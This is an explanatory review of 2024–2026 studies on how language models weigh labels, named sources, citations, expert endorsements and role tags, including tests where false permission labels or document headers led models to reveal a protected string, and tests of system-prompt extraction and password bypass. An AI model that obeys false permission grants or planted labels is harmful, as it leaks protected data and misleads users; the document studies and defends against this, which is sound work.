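With the statement, Qwen's disclosure rate fell to 20.5%, which is surprisingly low. If the statement had only cancelled the false label, the rate should have returned to about 87.0%, its level without that label. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the same effect on a smaller scale. So the statement did more than correct a mistake about who wrote the label. It may also have reinforced the rule against disclosure, or made the models less responsive to the whole document. A useful control would repeat the disclosure rule at the same length and with the same emphasis, without mentioning sources.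 Until someone runs it, the improvement helps developers but is weak evidence that the models had mistaken who wrote the label.

Developers can also avoid relying on the model's judgement. When Zhu's software replaced the dummy string with a placeholder after retrieval, the disclosure rate was 0.0% on both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, because the models had nothing to reveal.

### How stable the figures are

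Gemini's results differed between Zhu's two runs of a retrieval pipeline built in the style of LangChain, a common software framework for such applications. In the first run, Gemini never disclosed the string under either the official label or the permission label. In the second, which served as the comparison for the redaction test, it disclosed the string in 29.0% of trials under the official label and 22.5% under the permission label. With 200 trials per condition, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 58 disclosures under the official label.

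Zhu does not explain the difference between the two runs. A general fault in the pipeline seems unlikely, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates changed little, at 34.0% both times under the official label and 41.5% and then 36.0% under the permission label. The model behind the same name may have changed, or the access route may have been different. Zhu reached several of the models through compatible services rather than identical deployments by their makers. Bronder's tool-result rate also halved in four days under the same model name, though chance may account for some of that, since each run had only 24 trials.

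Zhu's settings may also have affected the results. The experiments used decoding with little randomness, but Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature, which controls randomness, at its default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 models. Google warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. The rates could be different for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default temperature and reasoning level.

The direction of Gemini's preference would probably be the same if M1 were repeated, because even a document rate of 29% would be far below the 87% for system text. However, the document rate might not be exactly zero again.

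Other studies point roughly the same way. Kumar and Chopra found that attributing a wrong answer to a verified source made seven of the eight models they tested give more wrong answers, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respect permissions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best overall of the ten models. They also wrote false source headers and false grants of permission into documents. The ten models followed these in only 25 of 300 runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of its 15 false grants. DeepSeek V3.2 is older than the model in M1, and the tasks differ, so this is supporting evidence, not a replication.

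M1 comes from a single-author preprint and covers two models. Zhu chose them because document labels had measurably affected one but had little effect on the other. The result shows that models can differ sharply in how they treat the same claim, but not how common either pattern is. The DeepSeek figures, from tests run in or before June, very probably describe the preview version of V4 Pro. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reports that an official release has since replaced that version.

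## Labels placed in front of a passage

A label can change what a model believes as well as what it discloses. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on belief with the belief test described earlier, which plants a wrong answer to each of 500 questions and changes only the label in front of it. A typical prompt opened with "Reference: The answer is (B)" and the text of option B, then gave the question and the options.

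GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the claim. With the claim, its adoption rate was 95.6% under "Instruction", 80.2% under "Reference", 72.4% with no label, 71.6% under "Evidence" and 11.4% under "Example". The split of 421 discordant pairs to none mentioned earlier comes from comparing "Instruction" with "Example".

Zhu and colleagues tested three other models with the same core labels:

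| Model | Correct without the claim | Planted answer expected anyway | No label | Instruction | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 1.6% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 2.5% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 6.4% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 7.8% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The "expected anyway" column is an estimate. Each planted option was chosen at random from the wrong options, usually nine, so a model should choose it in about a ninth of its ordinary errors.

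Most of the increase in adoption came from the claim itself, without any label. In all four models, the label "Example" lowered adoption by more than "Instruction" raised it, but it did not always remove the claim's effect. With that label, Qwen's adoption rate fell almost to the level expected without the claim, while GPT-5.5's was still about seven times that level and Llama's about four times.

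Qwen2.5-7B is an open model, so Zhu and colleagues could also read the probability it assigned to each option letter just before answering. They subtracted the log-probability of the correct option from that of the planted one. The difference averaged 9.2 under "Instruction", 9.1 under "Reference" and −5.7 under "Example". If these are natural logarithms, the planted option was typically about 9,900 times as probable as the correct one under "Instruction", while the correct option was typically about 300 times as probable as the planted one under "Example".

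Even under the label "Example", Qwen gave the planted option a higher probability than the correct one on 28.4% of questions, although it adopted the planted answer on only 7.8%. The figures can differ this much because Qwen often preferred a third option, and it got only 42.0% of the questions right unaided. Its answers come from these same probabilities, so they show how strongly Qwen preferred an option but not what produced the preference.

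### How the task changes the effect

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.5 in two other formats. In one, the claim was that a background passage gave the answer. In the other, the options had no letters and the model had to reply with a short phrase.

| Format | No label | Reference | Instruction | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct claim, reply with a letter | 72.4% | 80.2% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
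| Claim reported from a passage | 29.8% | 39.4% | 39.2% | 23.2% |
| Direct claim, reply with a phrase | 15.2% | 76.0% | 52.6% | 5.2% |

The passage version is the closest to retrieval-augmented generation, although it involved no search. Its largest gap between labels was only 16 points, compared with 84 in the main test, and the smaller gap is probably a better guide to an application like the router assistant. The wording, as well as the passage format, may have lowered the rates, since "a passage states that the answer is B" reports a claim without endorsing it.

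The phrase version tested whether the model was merely copying a letter. Copying can't explain the label effect, because only 0.4% of the replies contained an option letter and "Reference" still scored 71 points higher than "Example". But the order of the labels changed. "Instruction" scored 15 points higher than "Reference" when the model replied with a letter, but 23 points lower in the phrase version.

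On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, adoption fell almost to zero, even when the prompt presented the wrong answer as a previous solution. Zhu and colleagues think a planted claim works best when the model can reuse it directly as its answer. A model that does the arithmetic has its own result to compare with the claim. But the arithmetic prompts also had no list of options, and the problems may have been easier. In English, Ravikiran and Vohra measured adoption rates of 6.6% on questions that were easy for the other models in their study and 27.8% on questions that were hard for them.

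On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between labels depended heavily on the wording of the claim. In a run with six different wordings, adoption was 23.5% under the strongest label and 10.2% under "Example". This gap was 13 points, compared with more than 70 for the sentence in the main test, so the general pattern is more reliable than the size of the gap.

The request at the end of the prompt can also strengthen a label's effect. When GPT-5.5 was asked to answer "based on the reference above", adoption rose to 99.6% under "Reference" and 26.8% under "Example". A similar line in a retrieval template may make the model rely more on bad passages as well as good ones.

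### What the models may take a label to mean

A reader can reasonably discount a sentence labeled "Example", because it may only show what an answer looks like, without being offered as correct.

There is other evidence that models distinguish between asserting a sentence and reciting it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested them on the odd remark "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The remark stops being odd if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it. Most of the models accepted it more readily in that setting, and the controls indicated that they were responding to the reading aloud and not just to the classroom story. The models may have learned this from discussions of Moore's paradox, the philosophical puzzle about such remarks.

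Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar distinction by putting one label inside another, in a separate run on GPT-5.5:

| Label | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Reference | 82.6% |
| Example | 11.0% |
| Reference inside Example | 28.2% |
| Instruction inside Example | 5.8% |
| Example inside Reference | 26.2% |

They conclude that an illustrative frame limits the force of the label inside it, and that the model is not just reacting to keywords. The results do rule out a keyword effect in which each word changes adoption by a fixed amount. "Instruction" was the stronger label by itself, but inside "Example" it lowered adoption, while "Reference" raised it there. However, all three nested results also fit a cruder rule, that the word "Example" lowers adoption wherever it appears. A tester could check this by using the word without applying it to the claim, as in "Reference (see page 4 for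 an example)". A model that follows the meaning should then adopt the claim about as often as under "Reference" alone.

The claim and its label were both part of the user's prompt, so these results don't show that the models were mistaken about where the claim came from. When a user calls something a reference, a model that relies on it is trusting the user's description. The heading on the forum post is different because a stranger wrote it.

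The "Instruction" label also makes belief harder to test, because the developers' published rules give users the authority to instruct the model. A model that replies "B" after "Instruction: The answer is (B)" may be obeying the user without believing the claim. The 95.6% rate could include both obedience and belief, so the rate under "Reference" is a cleaner measure of belief.

### A meaningless label near the top of the scale

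On Llama-3-8B, the made-up word from the earlier comparison, "Zorple", had the highest adoption rate of any label, at 88.4%, followed by "Note" at 88.0% and "Instruction" at 85.4%. "Zorple" led "Note" by only two questions out of 500, but it led the unlabeled claim by 75. These results don't fit a simple scale of authority, on which a made-up word should have about the same effect as no label and rank below "Instruction".

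A nonsense label makes it possible to separate the effect of having a label from the effect of its meaning:

effect of a label = (nonsense label − no label) + (label − nonsense label)

For "Instruction" on Llama, this gives 15.0 − 3.0 = 12.0 points, so the presence of a label alone is enough to account for the whole increase. For "Example", it gives 15.0 − 56.4 = −41.4 points, so the meaning of that word, or at least something specific to it, has a large effect. How much of a label's effect comes from its meaning varies by model and task. In Zhu's disclosure test on Qwen3.5-397B, nearly all of the permission label's effect did.

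Models can strongly favor some meaningless strings over others, so "Zorple" may not be a fair stand-in for any meaningless label, as the calculation assumes. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to choose among arbitrary identifiers such as ZK and RV, and found uneven choices in 199 of 363 tests. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever RV appeared in the list. A tester should therefore use several made-up labels and average the results.

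Other rankings are also hard to fit on one scale. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the planted answer more often under "Hint" (89.0%) than under "Instruction" (81.2%), although a hint would normally have less authority. The models' rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 (1 means identical orders). Zhu and colleagues therefore claim only a coarse division, with "Example" at the bottom in every model.

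### Source names that help without a mention

Another June 2026 study, *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026), tested labels that software attaches to retrieved facts. The researchers rewrote passages as separate facts in JSON, a data format with named fields. They began with blank fields, then added dates of validity, then confidence scores and notes on conflicting sources. Finally, they added source details, including the web address, the extraction date and the number of times someone had verified the fact. The system prompt named these fields but contained no instructions for using them.

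On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the source details raised the average score of two GPT-4.1 models by 0.049, to about 0.28. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of a reply match the correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini never explicitly used the source details in its written reasoning. Even with instructions to cite the source of each claim, it did so in only 3% of replies.

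Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 40% of the gain came from removing an ID field in the same step. The source details themselves account for the rest, an improvement of about 0.03. They slightly lowered the score on TempLAMA, a set of questions about which facts were true at a particular date.

The layout had a larger effect than the source names. Converting the original passages into JSON facts with blank fields lowered the MuSiQue score by 0.078. Replacing the JSON with Markdown headings and bullet points raised the score by 0.086. The facts and blank fields were the same, so this gain came from the formatting and the shorter prompt.

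In another test, Zerhoudi and colleagues inverted every confidence score, so that the most reliable facts appeared the least reliable. Accuracy over 3,000 questions did not change. This is good evidence that the scores were not helping, but individual answers may still have changed. In Satla and Nagaraj's study, GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the option labels changed, but five answers had gone from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

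The models could read the scores. When the prompt told GPT-4.1-mini to use the metadata, the share of replies that referred to confidence rose from 14% to 70%, but accuracy fell by 0.192 on TempLAMA and 0.032 on MuSiQue. When asked which team a quarterback played for in 2012, the model chose an outdated record over the current one because the outdated record had a higher confidence score.

### How a label can matter when its content does not

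Some of these hidden effects may still involve the content, because a model can use a label without mentioning it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a bare assertion of a wrong answer to medical questions. GPT-5.4's visible reply did not mention the assertion in 87% of cases, and 61% of those replies gave the asserted wrong answer. Private reasoning is usually more revealing. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) studied 12 open models in cases where a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

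Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 pieces of reasoning in which a small open model reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The typical chance of the planted answer reached 50% about a third of the way through when the cue had been fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The cue had already influenced the early reasoning, though some of the late rise may reflect models settling on an answer near the end. The zero rate of explicit use in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the source names.

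A label can also change the result when the model makes no use of its content. A language model has no separate step for deciding whether to consult a label, so even a meaningless one such as "Zorple:" can have an effect. In ordinary text, a word followed by a colon often introduces something important, such as a definition or an answer, so a model may have learned to give more weight to whatever comes after the colon. This would explain Llama's result, although Zhu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

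Added text can improve a model's score for reasons unrelated to the text's content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French–English vocabulary to English test questions improved a small French model's score by 2.3 points. Adding unrelated material in the same format improved it by 2.6 points, so the translations could not explain the gain.

To show that a model uses a label's content, a tester must change the content and see whether the output moves in the right direction. Stated accuracy is convenient for this because probability theory gives the correct response. Suppose a source picks one of four options, is right with probability *r*, and otherwise chooses evenly among the wrong ones. Then:

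odds that the named option is right, given the hint = odds before the hint × 3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 25%, the multiplier is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At *r* = 0, the named option must be wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen and Gemma models with such hints. Both models became substantially more likely to choose the named option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. They became less likely to choose an option when told directly that it was not the answer, so they could use negative information in a simpler form.

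Larger models differ in how they treat such numbers. Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong answer to a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. These are the conditioned adoption rates:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
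| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude clearly responded to the source's stated reliability. Qwen3-32B followed the source in more than a quarter of cases whatever its stated reliability, so the mention of a source, or simply of an option, seems to have influenced it more than the source's record. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the stated reliability, but it rarely followed the source at all. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that models that recognised the more reliable source at similarly high rates could differ widely in how much its record influenced their choices.

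Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that source names help on MuSiQue because credible names make a model less likely to abstain and more likely to draw on what it learned in training. Their ablation compared records with and without source details, so it can't show whether the particular names mattered. A tester could check this by shuffling the names among the passages. If the gain remained when each fact carried the wrong source, the model would be responding to the presence of names rather than to the origin they indicate for each fact.

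## Named sources, experts and citations

Unlike a label such as "Reference", the name of a newspaper, physician or journal article identifies a claim's stated source. The name can be good evidence, because some sources are right more often than others, but anyone can type it into a forum post.

An early study suggested that signs of credibility have little effect on which text a model's answer agrees with. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Then they had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone either made no difference or made the answer agree with the paragraph less often, compared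 with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making the paragraph more relevant, by adding an opening line that said the text was about the question, made the answer agree with it much more often.

Wan and colleagues used models from 2023 and removed web addresses, publication dates and page headings from the prompts. They tested the effect of how credible a text sounded, but not the effect of its publisher's name. More recent studies include publishers' names.

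### Institutions, individuals and repeated text

In *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. One table might be attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. The sources were also invented, so no real newspaper's reputation could influence the result.

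Schuster and colleagues measured how much the names changed the model's choice:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without sources

They averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour either the first table or the second based on its position.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. When given the option to say that the question had no answer, most models rarely used it, and 11 of the 13 still produced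 the same ranking.

Asking a model which source is more credible cannot reliably replace this test. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its choices but was stronger, and in 38 it significantly contradicted them. Wan and colleagues had also found little relation between a model's ratings of single paragraphs and the paragraphs that won.

The ranking itself seems sensible. The models could know nothing about the invented entities, so the source was the only evidence they had, and a civil registry is a better authority on a birth date than an anonymous account. Their response to repetition is harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

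| How the prompt presents the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two users, with a separate table for each | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

The first and third versions made the models side with social media, but the second did not, even though it contains the same testimony as the first. The second copy in the third version came from the same user, so it adds no evidence. The models responded mostly to the number of copies, not the number of people who agreed. In a retrieval system, a false return period copied across several forum pages could outweigh the company's own help page.

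Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government and social media, two source types not included in the training.

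### Experts, students and crowds

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) studied whether more senior experts have more influence on language models. They tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. They added one line saying that a person thought a particular option was correct, without giving a reason. The person held one of four ranks in each field.

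These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on a set of medical questions. It answered 54.3% correctly without an endorsement.

| Who endorses the option | Change in accuracy, correct option | Change in accuracy, wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
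| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

When the physician endorsed a wrong option, the model's answers also became more confident.

In the first row, oddly, a student's correct answer did more harm than a wrong one. Perhaps the model treats a beginner's support as a reason to avoid an option. But adding any line to the prompt can also change the answers. On the same questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option than with no endorsement. Comparing the ranks with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the baseline.

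In the results from Mammen and colleagues, the highest rank usually had the largest effect, but the middle ranks were not always in order. On law questions, a wrong answer from a third-year student lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 25.4 points, compared with 21.5 for one from a law clerk. The hierarchy is therefore less consistent than they suggest when they describe it as clear across all the fields. They also conclude that reasoning models are no more resistant than others, but the evidence is weakened by their method, which read the answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, apparently without letting the models reason first.

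They also looked for a link between expert titles and expert style. For each model, they computed the average difference in internal activations between correct answers written like a professor's and correct answers written like a high-school student's. None of the answers mentioned a title. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it read a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, its accuracy moved back towards the baseline. This suggests that models process titles and style in partly the same way, though subtracting a random difference of the same size would have been a useful control.

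In September 2026, Ravikiran and Vohra reported results for larger and newer models, which they had tested in May with 1,000 questions in each of five languages: English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Over all models and languages, the conditioned adoption rate was 41.1% when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option and 12.5% when "most people" had. The rates by model were:

| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Student | Another AI assistant |
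| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |

The expert had the most influence on every model, but the order of the other three sources varied between models. The weak effect of "most people" need not conflict with the strong effect of repetition in Schuster and colleagues' study, because "most people" is a single sentence about many people. It resembles the version that named two users above one table, which also had little effect.

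The language results are hard to interpret. Claude's average rate over the four sources was 3.8% in English and 5.1% in Hindi, but between 20.1% and 24.0% in the other three languages. GPT-5.4's rate was lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English. The English questions came from a different benchmark and were easier (62% correct against 48%), so language itself may not explain the differences.

### When following a source makes sense

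A model that changes a correct answer because of an expert's error may still have reasoned sensibly, since it does not know that the expert is wrong this time. In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, 84.9% of valid answers were correct when the expert named the correct option, compared with 49.2% of all answers without any cue.

Probability theory gives a simple rule for when to switch. Suppose a model is confident in its own answer with probability *c* and considers the other options equally likely. A source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options. If its mistakes are independent of the model's and it names a different option, then:

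odds of the source's option against the model's own = [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *c*) ÷ *c*]

The number of options cancels out, and the odds favour the source exactly when *r* is greater than *c*. For example, a model that is 60% sure should follow a source that is right 80% of the time, because the odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1. The models were probably less sure of many of their correct answers than a real expert would be, so the 41.1% rate could include many reasonable switches.

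The rule assumes that the expert exists. In an invented example with ten options, real experts are right 90% of the time, but only half of the lines that mention an expert are genuine. The other half name an option at random. Such a line is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases, so a model that is 60% sure should keep its own answer. If the false lines always name a wrong option, the figure falls to 45%. A model therefore needs to estimate both how often such a source is right and how likely it is that the source made the claim. If it estimates only the first, it defers to unverified names.

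Some designs can show whether a model uses reliability sensibly. The simplest is to state the source's reliability and measure the model's confidence. Ravikiran and Vohra stated the reliability but didn't measure confidence. Even so, Qwen3-32B's adoption rate of 27.3% for a source that was right 20% of the time is hard to justify, because the model would have had to be less than 20% sure of more than a quarter of the answers it had got right. GPT-5.4 may have been too reluctant to follow good evidence, unless it had reason to doubt the stated reliability. Its adoption rate was 9.6% for a source that was right 90% of the time, although it answered only 46.0% of the questions correctly unaided.

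A tester can also use a source that provides no information, such as the repeated table or Guo and colleagues' source that was right no more often than chance. Any movement by the model towards the claim then comes from something other than evidence.

A tester can supply a record of a source's past answers instead of stating a percentage. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this for fictional informants who all make the same claim. It also discusses Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and co-authors that distinguishes between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement. Better information about sources can help only with the first problem.

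*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a game to separate trust in a reporter from the strength of the evidence. The model must judge which of two urns a chip came from. A simulated reporter draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate that figure. A report from a source with reliability *q* can multiply the odds by at most *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), however different the urns are. For this reporter, the limit is 4, so a model that estimates the reliability at 80% and then changes its odds tenfold is overreacting by its own estimate. The design also distinguishes declining to assess the reporter from giving a low estimate.

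None of these designs tests whether a model accounts for the possibility that the name is false. Testing this would require keeping the sentence about the expert fixed while varying whether the system message confirms the expert's identity. Neither Ravikiran and Vohra nor Mammen and colleagues did this, so their rates combine trust in experts with trust in an unsupported statement that an expert spoke.

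### What a citation adds

A model without a search tool can check a citation only against its memory, even though a citation looks easier to check than an anonymous expert. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, June 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a benchmark that pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. Its 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gives an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply was false.

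Averaged over true and false claims, any citation increased the error rate in all seven models. The clearest effect came from adding a fabricated citation to a true claim:

| Model | Errors on true claims without a citation | Increase with a fabricated citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 22.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 15.0 points |
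| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 10.2 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 3.2 points |

Khurana and colleagues call this the worst condition for every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B had a higher error rate on false claims without any citation (42.2%) than in this condition (24.1%).

They describe the overall effect as deference to authority, but the results for three models suggest nearly the opposite. Llama, Claude and GPT made more errors on true claims when a citation was present and fewer on false ones. For Claude, fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 points. If an error on a true claim means the model rejected it, these models believed claims less often when someone cited a source. This would fit Wan and colleagues' finding that added references did not make a text more convincing. The two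 Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, so a citation made them worse at telling true from false.

Some of the extra rejections may be justified. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. For general knowledge, the real citations were publications from the other three fields, so they did not support the claims beside them. If a prompt credits a true fact to an irrelevant law article, a model can reasonably reject the citation, and the judging model may have counted some of these rejections as errors. The effects of wording fit this explanation. Opening with "According to" and a source was among the two worst formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year caused the fewest errors for six.

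The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented article in a minor journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. In the other studies, professional rank and newspaper circulation did have an effect. One possible reason is that a title like "board-certified physician" or a circulation figure puts the source's standing in the prompt, whereas a model must have learned a journal's reputation in training. Adding "a leading journal" or "a minor journal" to the citation would test this. The tasks also differ, since a model judging a single claim can reject it, while Schuster and colleagues' models usually had to choose between two sources.

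### Documents against users

Li, Chu and colleagues, in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (April 2026), compared how models treat assertions from users and from documents, which retrieval systems regularly combine. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge and arithmetic. A prompt could contain an assertion from the user, one from a document, both or neither, and each assertion could be right or wrong.

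They estimated how much a correct assertion from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini on everyday knowledge, the figures were 12.1 for the user and 18.4 for the document, a ratio of 0.66. A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the average was 0.90.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this preference, lowering the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this.

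The wording may account for part of the preference for documents. In the everyday questions, users "think", "suppose" or "assume" that an answer is right, while documents "state" or "indicate" it. A careful reader would also give less weight to an assumption. The preference almost disappeared when the assertions were longer and repeated details from the question, with the ratio rising to 0.97 and 0.99 on the two datasets. Ravikiran and Vohra cite a 2025 study with the opposite result, in which retrieval-augmented models gave too much weight to information from users when it conflicted with retrieved evidence. Li and colleagues did not use real retrieval. They put document assertions, in lines such as "documents say", in the same prompt as the user's, so their comparison tests the effect of the claimed source and not of the channel through which the text arrives.

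For most of the models, the bigger problem was telling correct assertions from wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it adopted a correct assertion in 78% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and the source, but when it was right, it kept its answer against a wrong assertion in only 31% to 41%. The wrong assertions were unusually tempting because Li and colleagues chose the incorrect option that the model considered most likely.

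They then fine-tuned two models in two ways, either on plain questions or on a mixture of prompts with right, wrong and conflicting assertions. The correct answer was the target in both cases. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | No assertion | Correct assertions | Wrong assertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Plain questions | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% |
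| Mixed prompts | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% |

The mixed training made the model much more resistant to wrong assertions, but also less likely to accept corrections. When the model had been wrong, it adopted a correct assertion in 65% of cases, down from 92%. Li and colleagues say that the model now discriminates between helpful and harmful information, but at least part of the improvement came from giving less weight to all assertions.

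### Human and AI authors

Most of these studies change only the name on a claim. Abolghasemi's Leiden thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (March 2026), also varies who wrote the text. Abolghasemi gave a model a question and ten documents, one of which contained the answer, and asked it to answer and cite its sources. Llama 3 had paraphrased some of the documents without adding information. In the labeled conditions, each document had a label naming its author as a human or a language model, and in half of those conditions the labels were reversed.

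The table shows Llama 3 8B's citation precision, the share of cited documents that contained the answer, on 500 questions. The nine other documents always had the opposite kind of author and the opposite label from the document containing the answer.

| Actual author of the document with the answer | Label says human | Label says language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 59.9% | 44.8% |
| Language model | 57.2% | 45.4% |

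Changing the label moved precision by 12 to 15 points, while changing the actual author moved it by less than 3. GPT-4 and Mistral also preferred the human label, though in GPT-4 the effect was only about 6 points. All three models are now old. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Abolghasemi replaced the word "human" with ordinary names.

The labels had much less effect on the answers themselves. Swapping them changed the share of correct answers on these questions by less than three percentage points in all three models. A reader who checks the cited documents could therefore get a distorted picture of where a correct answer came from. The labels were not evidence for this task, because whether a document contains the answer does not depend on who wrote it. A label would be evidence if, for example, it identified the writer of a medical opinion as a physician.

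## Position in the prompt and role tags

The application controls role tags and position in the prompt, but not labels and names. Role tags and position usually change together, because applications nearly always put the system message first. A model that obeys text with the system tag and a model that obeys whatever comes first would therefore give the same replies during training. Training corrects a model only when its output is wrong, so it doesn't push the model towards obeying the tag, and the model may learn whichever rule is easier.

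The rules can lead to different behavior when a prompt has an unfamiliar layout. Suppose the broadband company's system message opens with two pages of company history before the instructions for handling returns. A model that goes by the tag would follow those instructions as usual, while one that goes by position might give them no more weight than the customer's message.

### Two shortcuts in a training experiment

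In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated which rule models learn. They first fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and co-authors' instruction hierarchy. In the test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and a sentence cancelling this restriction appeared in either the user message or the system message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had made the model less sensitive to which message contained the sentence, probably because it had learned to resist such sentences wherever they appeared.

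For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore kept attacks out of the training data. The system message always contained a task, and the user message was only material for that task. They wrote about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions and made the user messages deliberately ambiguous. In one example, the task is to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

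They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these examples. They then tested it as a password-protected access system, with user messages that tried to extract the system message or gain access without the password. The model had seen no such attempts in this training, so it could not have learned there to recognise their wording. These are the shares of attempts it resisted:

| Test set | Before training | First training set | Swapped examples added |
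| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction, Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
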